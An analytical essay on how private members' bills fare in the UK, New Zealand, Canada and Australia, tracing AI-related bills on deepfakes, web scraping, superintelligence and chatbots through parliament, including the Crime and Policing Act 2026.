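The Institute for Government counts 2,516 private members' bills in the sessions from 2010 to 2024. Of these, 698 (28 percent) had a second reading debate scheduled in their first house, and 110 (4.4 percent) became law. Most bills failed early, but more than half of those that passed second reading and got a committee date in their first house became law. Only 15 fell in the second house after a second reading there.

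About three quarters of the 110 came from the Commons ballot. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* gives figures by session, which can be used to calculate the chance of success for each route. The figures cover 220 ballot bills from eleven ballots. The very short session in autumn 2019 added none because it ended before MPs could introduce any private members' bills. The total of 2,520 bills is four more than the Institute's, which makes no practical difference.

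| Route | Bills introduced, 2010–24 | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons ballot | 220 | 83 | 38% |
| Presentation | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
| Started in the Lords | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Ten minute rule | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |

The 38 percent success rate applies only to MPs who have already won a place in the ballot. PoliticsHome reports that 395 MPs entered one ballot for 20 places, so each had a 5 percent chance of winning one. Multiplying the two percentages gives each entrant about a 1.9 percent chance of getting a bill into law, or roughly one law for every 52 entries. That is only slightly higher than the rate for presentation bills, although the presentation rate includes two unusual 2019 Acts meant to prevent a no-deal Brexit, for which MPs voted to take over government time.

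The number of ballot bills that become law also varies widely between sessions. Sixteen did in 2022–23 and four in 2023–24, which a general election cut short. An MP's place in the draw matters less than one might expect. In the first two sessions after the 2010 election, half of the 16 successful ballot bills came from MPs drawn eleventh or lower. Those MPs had little chance of a long debate, so they had good reason to choose bills that nobody would oppose.

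Handout bills could raise the overall success rate considerably. Suppose a quarter of the 220 winners took one and 90 percent of these passed. Handout bills would then account for about 50 of the 83 laws, and the other 165 winners would have had a success rate of about 20 percent. These proportions are invented, since the Hansard Society's table does not separate handout bills from the rest, but an MP should expect odds well below 38 percent for a bill that ministers dislike.

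In the 2024–26 session, six of the 20 ballot bills (30 percent) became law. They dealt with absent voting in Scotland and Wales, imports of pets, insurance limits for spaceflight, unauthorised entry to football matches, licensing hours and research into rare cancers. Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* shows that two presentation bills also became law, on livestock worrying and on secure academies for young offenders. These eight were among the 64 Acts listed in Parallel Parliament's *Acts of Parliament currently before Parliament*, and none was about AI. The last nine Acts of the session, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th April 2026* (2026), were all government bills.

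Private members have done better in the past. They got 172 bills into law in the 1960s, including the 1967 reforms of the laws on abortion and homosexuality. Harold Wilson's government was willing to find extra parliamentary time for reforms it did not want to sponsor. Later governments have more often put such questions in their own bills and given MPs a free vote.

### New Zealand and Canada share time differently

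New Zealand also uses a lottery, but it draws bills instead of names. Every second Wednesday, the House gives priority to members', local and private bills. New Zealand Parliament's *Proposed Members' Bills* explains that the order paper for those days must contain at least eight members' bills awaiting first reading, and that officials hold a ballot whenever a place comes free. A member has to submit a full draft before entering. The draw uses an old biscuit tin. Collins's *Politics in a biscuit tin* reports that it usually holds about 90 bills, no more than one from each MP.

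With 90 bills in the tin, each has about a 1.1 percent chance of filling any single vacancy. Unlike a British entry, a bill that isn't drawn can stay in the tin for the next draw. If 30 places came free and the number of bills stayed at 90, a bill would have about a 28 percent chance of being drawn. Speeches have time limits, so a bill that is drawn will probably reach a vote.

A proposed bill can also skip the lottery and go straight to introduction if 61 MPs who hold no executive office publicly support it. That is roughly a majority of the whole House, and ministers do not count towards it, so the sponsor needs support from several parties. This route suits a measure that most members want but ministers have not found time for.

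Governing parties lower the opposition's odds in the lottery by having their own backbenchers enter bills, and each one drawn takes a place on the order paper. Collins describes a week in which all but one of the members' bills debated came from the government's side, including Laura McClure's bill on deepfakes. Opposition members' bills sometimes pass. RNZ's *Categories and strategy* (2025) reports that Labour MP Camilla Belich's wage theft bill passed after New Zealand First broke with its coalition partners to support it.

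New Zealand's government can veto a bill that would cost a lot, even after a majority has voted for it, but it must issue a certificate explaining the effect on public finances. A British minister can get much the same result more quietly by never moving a money resolution.

Canada's House of Commons randomly orders its members' names at the start of each parliament, leaving out ministers and their parliamentary secretaries. The first 30 members with a bill or motion ready form the queue for debate, called the order of precedence, and the House adds more names from the list as the queue shortens. A bill normally gets two separate hours of debate at second reading, followed by a vote. Opponents cannot prevent the vote by prolonging debate, so a sponsor can use the weeks between the two hours to seek votes. A bill that needs new spending cannot have a final vote without a recommendation from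 ministers.

In Australia's House of Representatives, a selection committee arranges private members' business, mostly on Mondays. Only a few dozen bills from private members and senators have become law since 1901, including the one that legalised same-sex marriage in 2017. India's parliament gives private members part of Friday afternoon, but it last passed one of their bills in 1970. Reserved time alone is not enough, because a bill also needs a guaranteed vote and a government that will accept losing that vote.

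### What members gain from winning a lottery

It is hard to tell whether proposing laws helps a politician win votes, since an energetic member may both write more bills and campaign better. A lottery for the chance to propose a bill removes that problem, because members who win and lose the draw should be alike on average beforehand.

*A Natural Experiment in Proposal Power and Electoral Success* (2014), by Peter Loewen and colleagues, used the Canadian list to compare the later election results of members who had their turn to propose a bill or motion with those of members who did not. Parliaments often end before the House has worked through the list, so chance decides which members get a turn before the next election. For members of the governing party, the right to propose a single bill or motion added 2.7 percentage points to their vote share and raised their chance of winning by about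 7 percent. Loewen's team found no such benefit for opposition members.

*Luck of the Draw?* (2018), by Brian Williams and Indridi Indridason, used the random order of the British House of Commons ballot to test whether proposing a bill wins an MP votes. MPs in marginal seats were more likely to seek a bill. Proposing one brought a modest gain in votes, which came mainly from the proposal itself, whether or not it became law.

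These results help explain why MPs introduce so many bills that have almost no chance of becoming law. The sponsor of a chatbot bill can benefit from local coverage of its introduction even if the House never debates it. A campaign group may therefore find a sponsor easily but struggle to find one who will spend months negotiating definitions with a department. A sponsor who wants votes can also sincerely want the bill to become law.

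Both studies compared election results rather than policy, so they cannot show whether parliament legislates on a harm sooner because an MP who wanted to address it won the draw. The British ballot would be a poor place to test that, because MPs enter only their names and nobody knows what the losers would have proposed. New Zealand's would be better because its parliament publishes the bills awaiting the draw, so a researcher could follow the drawn and undrawn ones and see which subjects later became law by any route.

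### Reform, and the case for a filter

The Commons Procedure Committee, which reviews the House's rules, concluded in 2016 that the British process for private members' bills had been "largely reduced to an exercise in futility". Most reformers want these bills to work more like government bills, with a timetable and a vote. In 2011 Brazier and Fox proposed letting a few well-supported bills carry over to the next session, deciding whether to limit the length of speeches, spending more on drafting, and holding report stage in a committee instead of the chamber. They also wanted to end the government's control over how many committees can consider private members' bills at once. The Procedure Committee endorsed many of these ideas in 2013, including timetabling, but nothing changed. When it tried again in the 2015–16 session, its chair, Charles Walker, called the government's answer "a deeply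 disappointing response", according to the Hansard Society.

Defenders say the present rules stop bad law. Eric Forth and David Maclean, two Conservative MPs who blocked many private members' bills after 1997, argued that parliament already passed too much legislation and that many of these bills were badly thought out and drafted. They had a point about preparation, since officials and lawyers have usually worked on a government bill for months, while an MP who wins the ballot may not yet have chosen a subject.

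Time is also a constraint. MPs introduced about 180 private members' bills per session between 2010 and 2024. If the House divided its 65 hours equally, each bill would get about 21 minutes for all its stages.

The present filter selects poorly for quality. An objection at 2.30 stops a bill that the House has not discussed, whatever its merits. The upskirting bill failed this way, and within a year parliament had passed a government law for the same purpose. Whether a bill is talked out depends on how strongly a few opponents feel and how many supporters can stay in London on a Friday. Handout bills pass easily because ministers want them, not necessarily because they are well made. The Scottish Parliament filters bills earlier. A member there normally has to consult the public and find 18 supporters from several parties before introducing a bill, so people have at least looked at the proposal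 before it can fail.

Choosing bills on merit requires someone to judge them. Reformers suggested the Backbench Business Committee, a group of MPs that already schedules some debates. In 2015 it declined, saying that it could not objectively rank competing campaigns to change the law and that a random ballot was better. Gover favours concentrating the available time on the bills most likely to succeed. McKee reports the counter-argument that even a bill with no chance of passing can have a "campaigning benefit", which fewer members would get under a stricter system.

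Canada's rule suggests a smaller reform that would keep the lottery. If each of the 20 ballot winners had a two-hour second reading and a guaranteed vote, the debates would take 40 of the 65 hours and leave 25 for later stages. A contested bill could use up much of that, so the House might need a few more Fridays. MPs could still use presentation and ten minute rule bills to get publicity. The government would lose the most, because it would have to defeat a popular bill in an open vote instead of letting it run out of time.

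## Which AI bills suit a private member's slot

Backbenchers decide the scope of their own bills, though they cannot change how their parliament shares out its time. A narrow bill that rewords an offence police and courts already enforce may need only a few clauses. A broad bill gives companies or public bodies new duties and usually sets up a regulator to enforce them.

### A new definition or a new regulator

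Sexual deepfakes suit a narrow bill because many countries already punish people who share real intimate pictures without consent. A member can add fake pictures to the definition of that offence. Bailie (2026) compared deepfake laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* and found that legislators had fitted their new offences into each country's existing criminal law. The sponsor still has to decide whether to punish making a picture as well as sharing it, whether prosecutors must prove a motive, and how heavy the penalty should be. Australian federal law sets a maximum of six years in prison for sending a sexual deepfake, or seven if the sender also made it. England and Wales punish making one without consent, but only magistrates' courts can try the offence. Members can settle questions like these in a short debate, and the sponsor can borrow wording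 from other countries' laws.

A sponsor worried about children using chatbots needs a much more detailed bill. It has to define a companion chatbot, say how companies must check ages, and name someone to inspect them. Companies may dispute the definition, privacy groups may dislike the age checks, and ministers may not want to pay for the inspectors. In the House of Commons, any of these opponents needs only one MP willing to block the bill on a Friday.

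The risk of an objection can rise quickly as a bill gains provisions. If each provision that changes the law had an invented 5 percent chance of provoking an objection, a bill with two such provisions would escape objection about 90 percent of the time, one with nine about 63 percent, and one with 42 about 12 percent. This calculation treats the provisions as independent, which exaggerates the drop, since an MP who dislikes one part of a bill often dislikes the rest. Some additions also make an objection less likely, such as an exemption for research that wins over a likely opponent.

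A lone objector matters less in New Zealand and Canada, but a broad bill there still has to survive a committee and ministers' objections to its cost.

Private members' time therefore favours bills on harms that resemble existing crimes, however serious other harms are. AI-made child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes are easy cases. Someone refused a loan because of a faulty algorithm is also a victim, but there is usually no existing crime for a backbencher to extend. Frontier AI is harder still, because its worst potential harms have not happened yet and no existing offence comes close to describing them.

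### Laura McClure's deepfake bill

Laura McClure, a backbencher from ACT, a small party then in New Zealand's governing coalition, lodged a narrow bill on 12 May 2025. New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2025) has six clauses, only two of which change the law. The others give the title, the start date and the names of the two Acts it amends, the Crimes Act 1961 and the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015. The two clauses that change the law widen each Act's definition of an "intimate visual recording" to include images "created, synthesised, or altered" without the subject's knowledge or consent. Existing offences would then apply to fake images too, with no new agency or budget. McClure called the bill "a simple tweak to existing laws" in ACT New Zealand's *Parliament will vote on ACT MP's bill to ban deepfake abuse* (2025).

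Even two clauses can be disputed. The new definition covers an altered picture of a person in only their underwear and has no exception for satire. McClure said her bill would not reach satire or art, but a satirist who put a politician's face on a body in underpants would have to rely on a protection elsewhere in the two Acts. A select committee can fix a problem like this with a sentence or two.

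McClure first tried to gather 61 supporters from outside the executive so that her bill could skip the ballot. In ACT New Zealand's August press release, *ACT welcomes Te Pāti Māori support for bill to stop deepfake harm* (2025), she welcomed the backing of Te Pāti Māori, which seldom agrees with her party, and urged the other parties to follow. New Zealand Parliament lists 16 supporters, including McClure. Six were ACT ministers or under-secretaries, so only 10 counted toward the 61, leaving her 51 short.

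Nobody from National, Labour, the Greens or New Zealand First signed, although none of them voted against the bill when it reached the House. They may have thought existing law was enough, as some of McClure's critics argued, or seen no reason to let another party's bill go ahead of others. Even a bill that nobody opposes can lack enough active supporters to get priority.

McClure's bill got its slot by lottery. New Zealand Parliament's *Members’ bills ballot for Thursday, 23 October 2025* (2025) lists 76 bills, from which officials drew two, McClure's and Catherine Wedd's bill on age limits for social media. Each bill had a 2.6 percent chance of being drawn that day. Reuben Davidson's much broader bill to put online safety duties on internet companies was also in the ballot but was not drawn. Narrow drafting did not improve McClure's odds, so her bill is evidence of how a narrow bill fares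 once it has a slot but does not show how to get one.

She had waited 164 days for the draw. The first reading debate began 188 days after the draw, on the evening of 29 April 2026, and stopped when the time for members' bills ran out. It resumed on 20 May, when the House passed the first reading unanimously, as Dexter reported in *Deepfake bill gets unanimous support*. The bill took 373 days from lodging to that vote, and opponents in the chamber caused none of the delay.

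Agreement came easily partly because members could support the bill for different reasons. Paul Goldsmith, the justice minister, linked it to a new law against stalking. New Zealand First's David Wilson said that an independent online safety regulator would also be vital. If McClure had put that regulator into her bill, she would have had to defend its powers and cost, and might have lost the unanimous vote.

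The bill then went to a select committee, which took public submissions until 18 June. New Zealand Parliament's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026) lists the committee's report as due on 19 November, twelve days after the general election. The bill was still in committee in August. In New Zealand, unfinished bills lapse when a parliament ends, but the new House can vote to reinstate them. This bill's survival would then depend on whether the reinstatement motion names it, since its unanimous first reading does not bind the new parliament.

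### Five proposals at Westminster

British backbenchers have mostly proposed broader bills on AI, through routes that differ greatly in how likely a bill is to get a proper debate.

| Sponsor | Subject | Route | What the bill would create | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Holmes | AI in general | House of Lords | A new AI Authority, principles and company duties | Finished its Lords stages in May 2024 and fell; reintroduced in March 2025, with no later stage |
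| Damian Hinds | Automated web scraping | Commons ballot | A registration scheme and duties on operators | Introduced in June 2026; listed for second reading on 16 October |
| Chi Onwurah | Digital twins | Ten minute rule | A ban without explicit consent | Planned for 9 September 2026 |
| Alex Sobel | Superintelligence | Ten minute rule | Offences, inspections and a duty to seek a treaty | Introduced on 8 September 2026; listed for second reading on 13 November |
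| Dawn Butler | AI likenesses | Not stated by Butler | A consent rule, civil claims, offences and duties on AI providers | Introduced by November 2026, by her account |

A listed date gives a bill only a place in that Friday's queue.

A broad bill can also be short. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, used only nine clauses in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, three more than McClure. But the first clause requires the Secretary of State to create an AI Authority through regulations, and others cover general principles for AI, supervised trials of new products, and an officer responsible for AI. The bill is short because it leaves most of the difficult decisions to regulations that ministers would write later. Leaving them until later saves debating time, but it will not persuade a minister who does not want a new regulator.

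Holmes introduced the bill in November 2023. The Lords gave it a second reading in March 2024, dispensed with committee stage in April and held the third reading on 10 May, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023). The Lords thus passed a proposal to regulate the whole of AI without line-by-line examination, which is better evidence of how gently peers treat each other's bills than of its chances of becoming law. The prime minister called an election twelve days after the third reading, and the bill fell when parliament was dissolved, according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*.

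Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?* reports that Holmes reintroduced the same text on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows nothing after first reading, so the second attempt got less far than the first. The bill could not carry over into the session that began in May 2026. Holmes kept arguing for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill" in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), and Parallel Parliament records that he opened the Lords debate on the subject that June. Peers can question a minister in such a debate, but it cannot change the law.

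Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, had the most valuable slot of the five. His bill concerns software that automatically visits websites and copies what others have published there. AI companies use such software to collect training material. The long title of UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) provides for registering the software's operators and imposing duties on them. Running the register and checking its entries would probably require public spending, and so a money resolution from ministers. A narrower version might require the software to identify itself and let website owners sue if it did not. That would help creators less but reduce Hinds's dependence on ministers.

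In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah proposed a ban on making a digital twin of a person without their explicit consent, with exemptions for uses such as educational research. She defined a digital twin as a computer model of a real person that imitates their appearance, their thinking or both. She used the test for consent that data protection law already applies to sensitive information, so she did not have to invent and defend a new one.

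The rest of her proposal is very broad, because she wanted it to cover both deepfakes and the profiles that companies use to predict behaviour and target advertising. Hardly anyone in parliament will defend making a fake nude of a classmate, but many more will listen to companies that depend on advertising. Putting both in one bill gives opponents of the advertising rules a chance to stop the deepfake rules as well.

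In November 2026, Dawn Butler, another Labour MP, wrote that she had "recently introduced" a similar measure, an Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill (Butler, 2026, *Dawn Butler MP*). By her account, it has gone beyond a campaign proposal, but she did not name its route or a second reading date. It would require a person's consent before anyone used AI to generate their likeness, including their voice. People could sue over breaches, some breaches would be crimes, and AI providers would have to act against misuse. The bill's introduction does not show that a finished text exists.

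### Forty-two clauses on superintelligence

Alex Sobel's bill is by far the broadest of the five. Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it under the ten minute rule. ControlAI, a campaign group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, wrote the draft. The draft, titled the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses and defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

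Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked on such a system would face up to life in prison, and companies could pay fines of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The Home Secretary would keep a register of major suppliers of computing power, send inspectors to test AI systems and order companies to suspend work. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban and hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

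The draft also covers work that falls well short of superintelligence. Pursuing automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of AI development with some independence, would be a crime. ControlAI's reason is that such systems could make superintelligence much more likely. MPs could spend a whole Friday on one objection alone, that companies may use the same methods to design safer models or better chips and the draft makes no exception for good intentions.

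The bill also contains drafting mistakes. The clause that sets a penalty for ignoring safety precautions cites the wrong subsection, one about the Home Secretary's duty to review an assessment, so read literally, it attaches the penalty to no offence. Government drafters would correct that in minutes, but a backbencher whose bill ministers oppose cannot count on their help. Lacking that help matters more when a bill contains many cross-references.

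The government did oppose it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, on the day of Sobel's speech, that ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Stan (2026) gave the date for second reading as 13 November in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

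MPs almost certainly did not debate the bill that day. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead a general debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake had requested it in time set aside for backbenchers, with no bill before the House. MPs could therefore discuss regulating advanced AI at length only in a debate that could not change the law.

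### Australia and Canada

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's House of Representatives, has introduced both a narrow AI bill and a broader one. The narrow bill, from July 2025, would ban AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse material. The broader one, introduced on 7 September 2026, covers automated decisions by federal agencies. According to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) from OPAX, which tracks Australian bills, agencies would have to assess the risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable for them. OPAX lists the second reading as starting on the day the bill was introduced, and lists no counted vote.

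Chaney's later bill needs no new criminal offence, but it is still broad because it would apply across the federal government. A tax office, a benefits agency and an immigration department could each ask for an exemption, and ministers would have to settle those requests before supporting the bill.

In Canada, the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner combined the two approaches in Bill C-412, which she introduced in September 2024. It would have extended the offence of sharing intimate images to deepfakes and put duties on online platforms that children use. The bill died when parliament was dissolved in March 2025. A separate deepfake bill might also have died, because little time was left, but it would have let members vote for the new offence without first agreeing on how to regulate platforms.

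### Bills meant to pass and bills meant to put pressure on ministers

Whom a sponsor asks for help often shows what the bill is for. McClure asked other MPs to sign so that her bill could reach the floor sooner, while Butler asked the government to adopt hers. Sobel stated his purpose in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He accepted that his bill might not produce an international agreement but said it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

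A broad bill is less of a handicap when its sponsor does not expect it to pass. A bill with forty-two clauses shows ministers that the campaigners have thought about definitions, penalties and inspections, and it gives journalists something definite to report. The ten minute rule suits this purpose well because it lets the sponsor make a speech in a busy chamber.

A bill meant to pass succeeds if it becomes law with its main provisions intact and then makes a difference in practice. McClure said in August 2025 that nobody had been prosecuted that year for publishing an intimate visual recording, even though that was already a crime. She expected clearer law to give victims the confidence to go to the police. If prosecutions stay near zero after her definition takes effect, the obstacle was probably enforcement and a narrow amendment was the wrong remedy. Researchers could check this within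 a year or two by counting complaints, prosecutions and convictions.

A pressure bill is harder to judge, because sponsors can call almost any failed bill a success at raising awareness. They can avoid that excuse by saying beforehand which decision they want from ministers, and by when. Suitable targets include a published draft, a place in the next King's Speech or a government amendment with the same effect. A minister's agreement to keep the matter under review should not count.

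On that standard, Sobel's bill had achieved little by early December 2026. Ministers had not accepted a ban, and they were already exploring narrower measures on the day he introduced the bill, so his speech cannot have prompted that work. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Burnham to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency. Burnham announced a G20 plan on AI safety that November, but not a ban. Two select committee reports, a cyberattack and the already scheduled presidency could all explain his decision at least as well as the letter.

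The letter is still useful as a count of supporters. Sobel wrote that more than 125 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's general call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, while roughly 70 people signed the letter for this ban. Campaigners may have had less time to collect signatures for the ban, but the gap fits the argument for narrow bills, since people who agree that something must be done often disagree about what. Even if all the letter's signatories had been MPs and had turned up on a Friday, they could not have saved the bill, because closing a debate takes 100 votes.

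Holmes's bill is harder to classify. He wrote a complete text and took it through the Lords once, which suggests that he wanted it to pass. But he had no sign of government support when he reintroduced it unchanged in 2025, and by then it served mainly to keep the question in front of ministers. By the summer of 2026, ministers were promising a regulation for growth bill instead of an AI Authority, so Holmes's bill had not yet worked as pressure either.

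An MP who wants both a law and a wider debate can use separate bills. Ballot places are rare, so the MP can save one for the narrow amendment and put the ambitious version in a ten minute rule bill, which takes only a speech to introduce, so little is lost if it fails.

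## Moving a backbench AI proposal into a government bill

A backbencher whose own bill is stuck can table its contents as an amendment to a government bill on a close enough subject, which ministers have already found time for. The slow part is gathering enough support, usually in the House of Lords, that ministers would rather settle than lose a vote. They normally settle by offering their own wording. A sponsor who accepts it gets professional drafting, the votes of the government's MPs, and floor time that the government had reserved for itself.

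The Lords is a better place than the Commons to add a backbench AI proposal to a government bill, because no party has a majority there and any peer can move an amendment and have it debated. A government with a large Commons majority can ignore a backbench MP's amendment with almost no consequences, but it has to respond to a defeat in the Lords.

### What a bill's scope allows

An amendment has to fall within the bill's scope, which is roughly its subject. In the Commons, the Speaker or the committee's chair decides this with advice from clerks. An amendment outside the scope is not debated. Scope depends more on the content of the clauses than on the bill's name. Very few amendments fit a bill with a single purpose, while almost any new offence fits a crime bill that already changes dozens of unrelated laws. Ministers can therefore have a bill drafted narrowly to keep out other people's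 proposals.

The Lords applies a looser test. An amendment must be relevant to the bill's subject, and clerks will tell a peer if they think it is not, but no presiding officer can rule it out. Only the House itself could refuse to consider it. Peers usually debate an amendment at committee stage and vote on it at report stage. At third reading, they may normally return to it only to clear up uncertainty or to let ministers keep a promise.

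The scope of available bills can also change the remedy a sponsor proposes. A sponsor who wants new duties on chatbot companies needs a bill that deals with online safety, and there may not be one for years. If the sponsor rewrites the proposal as a criminal offence, it will fit the next crime bill, which British governments introduce often. Sponsors therefore have a reason to propose offences even where a regulator might do more good.

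### How the two houses reach one text

If the second house changes a bill, the first house can accept each change, reject it or offer a substitute. The bill then goes back and forth until both houses agree on the same words, a process known at Westminster as ping-pong. If one house insists on its amendment, the other insists on rejecting it and neither offers a substitute, the bill falls. This is called double insistence, and it almost never happens.

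Each round uses some of the government's Commons time, so peers can get concessions even if ministers expect the Lords to give way in the end. Peers probably have more power over a bill that started in the Lords, because the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 do not apply to it. Those Acts let the Commons pass most other bills without the Lords' agreement after about a year.

### Baroness Owen's offence

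Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill on sexual deepfakes in September 2024. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent was already a crime in England and Wales, but making one was not. The long title of UK Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]* covers taking explicit pictures without consent, creating fake ones, and soliciting others to create them.

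Labour had promised in its manifesto to make creation a crime, but ministers did not support Owen's bill when peers debated it that December. The ministers said they were looking for a suitable vehicle. Within days Owen had put the text into an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill on the use of personal and business data that was then in committee in the Lords. She told peers that "the most appropriate legislative vehicle is the one that gets there quickest", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

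Ministers had planned to legislate through a crime and policing bill they had not yet introduced. By report stage in late January 2025 they had changed their minds, and Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister, moved a government amendment to the Data Bill but said he would withdraw it. In speeches reproduced on Parallel Parliament, he explained that the government's text made the offence depend on the maker's motive, while peers who had met him wanted it to depend on the victim's consent. He promised a new version for third reading a week later.

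Owen could have forced a vote that evening. Before she gave up that chance, two other peers, Lord Pannick and Lord Stevenson, got Ponsonby to say in the chamber that she could bring her own amendment at third reading if the government's fell short. They needed the assurance because peers have limited scope to reopen a subject at that stage. Without it, she would have given up her best opportunity and had only a promise to rely on.

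The government's second text was based on consent, but it left out solicitation, allowed a defence of "reasonable excuse" and made a fine the only penalty. Owen said the law punished fly-tipping more heavily. Ponsonby replied that prosecutors could usually add other charges that carried prison sentences, such as threatening to share the picture. Peers backed Owen by 302 votes to 132.

| | Government's first text, January 2025 | Government's second text, February 2025 | The Act, June 2025 |
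|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | To cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification | None needed | None needed |
| Pictures covered | Sexual acts and exposed intimate parts | Also intimate parts covered only by underwear | As in the second text |
| Asking someone else to make one | Not covered | Promised for the Commons | A separate offence, wherever the maker lives |
| Defence of reasonable excuse | None | Yes | Yes, with a compulsory review |
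| Maximum penalty | Fine | Fine | Prison, a fine or both |

The Commons rewrote the Lords' wording instead of deleting it, and fixed a problem Owen had raised about time limits. Prosecutors normally have six months after the offence to bring a charge that only magistrates can try, but a victim may not discover a fake picture until much later. The new limit is six months from when a prosecutor has enough evidence, and no more than three years from the offence.

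By May only the defence of reasonable excuse was still in dispute. Peers had voted to remove it, and ministers had put it back. Ministers argued that without it the offence would breach the right to free expression, since it could cover a realistic satirical picture of a politician in boxer shorts. They also said that AI companies needed to test whether their own models would produce such images. Owen cited the view of Pannick, a barrister, that prosecutors' discretion and the Human Rights Act already protected satirists. She asked why companies couldn't run their tests with pictures of people who had consented. She accepted the defence in return for a duty on ministers to review it and publish the result within two years of the offence taking effect.

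She was uneasy about that bargain because legislative time is limited. She pointed out that if the review finds that abusers are using the defence to escape liability, there may be no bill available to correct the problem.

Her own bill had meanwhile cleared the Lords. The Independent's *Deepfake abuse crackdown a ‘really important blow in battle against misogyny’* reported that nobody expected it to go further without government support, and it never became law. But it gave her a complete text to copy into the Data Bill, and its Friday debate showed how many peers agreed with her.

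The Data Bill became law in June 2025, nine months after Owen introduced her own. It is hard to say how much time she saved. Ministers were already committed to the offence, and the crime bill they had first chosen became law on 29 April 2026, so switching bills made the offence law about ten months sooner. But ministers did not sign the order to bring it into force until January 2026, although that order needed no floor time. Victims therefore gained a few months at most. The change from motive to consent matters more, and there is good evidence that peers caused it, because Ponsonby withdrew the earlier version in front of them.

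The 2025 offence does not include everything peers wanted. Baroness Gohir asked repeatedly for it to cover fake sexual audio, which Ponsonby called "a very novel and difficult aspect of law", but it covers only pictures and film.

A second private member's bill on AI cleared the Lords on the same Friday as Owen's. Its sponsor, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, wanted binding rules on how public bodies use algorithms to make decisions about people. The Data Bill would have been an obvious place for them because it also covered automated decisions. Being within its scope did not help him, however, because ministers wanted to loosen the rules. The resulting Act lets organisations make more decisions entirely by computer, provided they tell the person affected and let that person challenge the result and ask for a human to step in. A government whip told Clement-Jones only that ministers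 were "taking active steps" on the issues.

### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

The crime bill gave peers a second and much wider opportunity. It already contained an offence aimed at AI tools for making child sexual abuse material. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, had tried to amend the Data Bill on the same subject. During the crime bill's committee stage in the Lords, Baroness Bertin, a Conservative who had reviewed online pornography for the government, tabled an amendment on nudification tools.

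Ministers responded with their own clause on 23 February 2026. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that it would set a prison sentence of up to three years for anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a tool that a reasonable person would think was meant for generating intimate images. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone used the tool without consent. The two ministers said that points raised by peers had led to several other changes in the same batch. Two of these came from Owen, including an offence of taking a screenshot of an intimate picture that the sender had meant to disappear.

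Owen also pressed for a duty on platforms to take intimate images down quickly. The prime minister had announced on 19 February that platforms would have to do so within 48 hours of the images being reported. Owen moved an amendment on this at report stage, and on 2 March Levitt promised a government version. Hanson (2026) set it out on 20 March in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The government amendment requires platforms to remove the images, and search services to stop showing them, as soon as reasonably practicable and no later than 48 hours after they are reported.

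The duty became law on 29 April, 69 days after the announcement. In New Zealand, Laura McClure waited more than twice as long for officials to draw her two-clause bill from the biscuit tin. The comparison makes the British route look faster than it was, because the crime bill had entered the Commons more than a year earlier and the 69 days cover only the last part of its passage. Sponsors can move very fast if a suitable bill is already in the Lords when they start, but they can't arrange for this to happen.

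Kidron also took up chatbots in the crime bill. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, the Act makes it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. It also lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit the most serious online offences. That power would not cover a chatbot's sexual conversation with a 15-year-old if it were harmful but not illegal, so a backbencher who wants age checks on companion chatbots still has more to do.

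### What the Grok scandal added

In early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised pictures of real women and children. The public anger came while the crime bill was in the Lords, but the scandal may not explain everything that followed.

Grok may have sped up the clause, but the policy already existed. Seven months earlier, Parliament had made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake, and ministers had announced the ban on nudification tools in December 2025, in their strategy on violence against women and girls.

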